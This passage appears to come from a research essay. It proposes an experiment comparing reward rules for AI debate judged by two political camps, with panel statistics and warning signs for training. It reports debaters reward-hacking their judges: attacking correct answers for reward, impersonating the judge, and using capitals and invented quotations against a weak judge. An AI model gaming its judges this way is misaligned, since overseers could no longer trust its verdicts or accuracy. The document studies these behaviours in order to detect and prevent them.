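The size of the accuracy gain is less certain than the reported 99.9% probability that debate was better suggests. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

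Bob was told to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them because attacking earned him reward. An instruction to avoid identity appeals will probably fail in the same way if the appeals earn reward. In preliminary runs, debates that allowed draws did no better than training Alice alone, which is a bad sign for shared shift because it often rewards neither debater.

A test also needs a version of the model trained on true answers, as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows with two small models and school-level mathematics. Under one judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across all the judges, neither model's accuracy clearly improved. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but gave the smaller one no clear gain. The judges' rewards can therefore explain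 why the larger model did not improve, but the smaller one might not have improved under any reward.

### Why the result may not carry over to politics

The DeepMind judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so it could often check Bob's claims, but an R judge who doubts the city's injury figures can't recalculate them from the transcript. The DeepMind judge also had no political camp, so eight votes from that one model give no information about a panel whose members disagree because of their politics.

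Persuasion and accuracy may also conflict more on political questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they made the claims less accurate. Those models had no opponent to challenge them, so debate might do better, but the mathematics result isn't enough to establish that it would.

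The DeepMind researchers, in their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that a stronger AI judge that isn't used in training could stand in for the truth on tasks without clear answers. For the choice between police and medical teams, this would mostly measure agreement with the stronger model's values.

### A proposed comparison of four rewards

In this proposed design, the designer trains copies of one model on the same questions, each with one of four rewards: pooled majority, equal-weight average, own minimum or shared shift. Each reward needs at least three training runs, because a single run may do well by luck. The untrained model provides a baseline, and a version trained on true answers shows how much improvement is possible on factual questions.

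If the camps are the same size, pooled majority and the equal-weight average pick the same winners, so the designer should collect equal numbers of verdicts from each camp but give L's votes 70% of the weight under pooled majority. This simulates a lopsided panel without the extra noise that comes from collecting fewer verdicts from R.

The questions fall into four groups, here with invented examples:

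| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Truth suits L | Fewer people get hurt when medical teams respond |
| Truth suits R | Medical teams take longer to arrive at night |
| Both camps tend to err | One call in 5,000 ends in a serious attack, not one in 50 |
| No answer key | Which of two plans should the city choose? |

A hundred questions per group would provide fifty for training and fifty for testing. Half of the factual claims should be false as worded, so that a debater can't succeed by always answering "true". The third group also needs some true accusations against unpopular outsiders, because otherwise a model that rejected every accusation would look accurate.

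The designer can check the groups before any debate by asking other members of each camp what they believe. Rahman and colleagues also screened their COVID-19 claims for properties such as plausible wrong answers, reliable sources, no giveaways in the wording and little risk of going out of date.

On factual claims, debater A chooses "true" or "false" and B argues the opposite. Current models will already be able to answer many of these questions correctly, so the main danger is that A learns in training to abandon true answers that score poorly. On value questions, the designer randomly assigns each debater a fully written plan.

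The test questions should cover topics that never appeared in training. The DeepMind team found that tricks for convincing a judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Similarly, a slogan learned in policing debates might work just as well in debates about housing.

### Measuring what the debaters learned

Simulated judges can supply the training reward, but new people from both camps should judge the finished debaters, with each person reading only one debate. The designer should report how often A chooses the right answer, and how accurate L judges and R judges each are on truths that suit L and on truths that suit R.

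Raters from both camps then code the transcripts for identity appeals without knowing which reward produced each transcript. They should record separately whether an appeal tries to win judges, block the opponent or blame an absent party. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) applied similar coding to debates in which the judge chose wrongly, and found that the dishonest debater had played to the judge's false intuition in 29% of them. A cross-camp test should also code debates with correct verdicts, since identity appeals may be just as common there.

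Counting appeals doesn't show whether they work. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated influence from correctness using debates about detective stories. They rewrote the arguments of one side, sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes the one accusing an innocent suspect, to include logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or an early point meant to anchor the judge. Among 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

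Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than they found. Their method would still work for testing identity appeals. The designer could add the jibe about uniforms to the correct side's argument in some copies of a debate and to the other side's in the rest, then compare the verdicts in each camp.

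To measure blandness, the designer can ask each trained debater to recommend a plan for mental-health calls, then ask readers how many of the eight possible plans the recommendation rules out. The designer should also ask people who weren't represented on the panel whether they approve of the recommendation, including political independents and members of any group that the debaters often attacked.

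These comparisons require many judgments. Detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy between two rewards takes about 375 independent judgments per reward (at 80% power, with accuracy near 60%), and a five-point difference takes about 1,500. Testing the four rewards and the untrained model with two camps and four groups of questions, at 375 judgments per combination, would take 15,000 judgments. If each participant made one judgment and received the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid, this would cost $67,500 before fees. Judgments about the same question aren't fully independent, so the designer should spread them over many questions, whereas Liu and colleagues used only four stories.

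### Which results would favour each reward

| Reward | Results for it | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | Truths that suit R do as well as under the other rewards | Debaters insult R, or falsehoods that suit L win |
| Equal-weight average | Insults become rare and both camps' truths do well | Debaters keep insults that gain more in one camp than they lose in the other |
| Own minimum | Identity appeals become rare and debaters still expose errors | Debaters stop challenging each other, or their plans become vague |
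| Shared shift | Both camps move toward the truth more often than under the average | Blocking appeals increase, or most debates earn nothing |

The own minimum and shared shift rules should have to beat the equal-weight average as well as pooled majority. The average is simpler, already protects the smaller camp, and gives debaters the same reward as the zero-sum minimum and product rules.

The designer should publish the standard for success before seeing the results. For example, a reward might have to halve the number of identity appeals without lowering accuracy by more than five points on either camp's truths. Checking the accuracy condition would take the larger sample of about 1,500 judgments.

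The questions that both camps get wrong need a separate comparison with the untrained model. If all four rewards make accuracy worse on these questions, changing the formula probably won't help, and the panel needs different judges or a check against records. If only own minimum and shared shift make it worse, requiring agreement has probably increased the reward for appealing to prejudices that both camps share.

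### How small panels understate agreement

Suppose 60% of each camp would approve of an argument in the long run. In a panel of ten judges per camp, six approvals from each is the likeliest result, but one camp will often have fewer by chance, so the expected minimum is only about 0.51. With *n* judges per camp and a true approval rate of *p* in both, the expected minimum is approximately

*p* − √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(π*n*))

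The error is much smaller when the camps clearly disagree, because chance rarely changes which one is lower:

| Judges per camp | Expected minimum, true rates 60% / 60% | Expected minimum, true rates 80% / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Small panels therefore penalise the evenly supported arguments that the minimum rule is meant to favour. The first argument's true advantage is 0.20, but with ten judges per camp the measured advantage averages only 0.11. The equal-weight average doesn't have this bias, and neither does the product if the two camps' verdicts are independent. Reporting the product alongside the minimum would help show whether a low score comes from real disagreement or from a small panel.

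Shared shift has a similar problem. If the true average shift toward A's answer is four points in both camps, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected reward is about 2.4 points with 25 judges per camp and 2.9 with 100.

Adding copies of one AI judge doesn't solve this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of one family of models, and 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of another. At a correlation of 0.7, any number of copies is worth at most about 1.4 independent judges. The copies will usually all accept or all reject the same argument, so they can't represent a camp that is split 60 to 40. Mixing model families helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

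### How selection overstates the winner

The opposite error appears when a designer scores many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose a model writes 20 arguments, each with a true approval rate of 60% in both camps, and each argument's score is the lower of the two rates measured. With ten judges per camp, the highest score will average about 74%, because the winning argument happened to draw more favorable judges. With 100 per camp, it will still average about 65%.

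The same thing happens when a designer tries several versions of a debater and reports the one with the highest score. To avoid this, the designer can choose the version with one panel of judges and measure its score with another. The second panel must also be large, or the minimum will understate the winner's support.

Selection is still a useful and easy way to test a scoring rule before training. The research group Arcadia Alignment used it to study coding, puzzle and proof tasks in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). On ten coding questions, picking the solutions that a weak judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an AI critic removed this effect.

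For a cross-camp trial, the designer could generate one set of debates and use each of the four rewards to select winners from the same verdicts. With 20 opening arguments per question and ten replies to each, there would be 200 debates. Having ten people from each camp judge them all would take 4,000 verdicts and cost $18,000 per question at the same $4.50 rate. So simulated judges would have to make the first selection, and people would judge only the winners.

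This trial can't replace training. Arcadia Alignment warns that selecting answers one question at a time can't reveal tricks that a model learns to use on every question. The judges' shared weaknesses also matter more in training than in this trial, while the luck of a single panel matters less.

### Warning signs during training

Any of these signs is a reason to pause training and read the transcripts:

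- The reward rises while accuracy on the test questions stays flat or falls, especially on truths that suit one camp.
- Simulated judges approve more often, but new people from the same camp don't.
- One debater wins almost every debate. In the DeepMind experiment, this happened when Bob could write critiques of any length.
- Debates increasingly end with no reward, which may mean that debaters are blocking each other.
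- Debaters stop pointing out each other's errors, or disputed facts such as injury figures disappear from the debates.
- Attacks on absent groups become more common, or final recommendations rule out fewer plans.
- Debaters write about the verdict instead of the question. When Alice trained alone, she learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her answers did this by 30% of the way through training.
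- Debaters use more capital letters, bold text or invented quotations. Bob did all of these when the researchers weakened the judge.
- AI judges' explanations get shorter and more superficial. In the runs without Bob, they shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.
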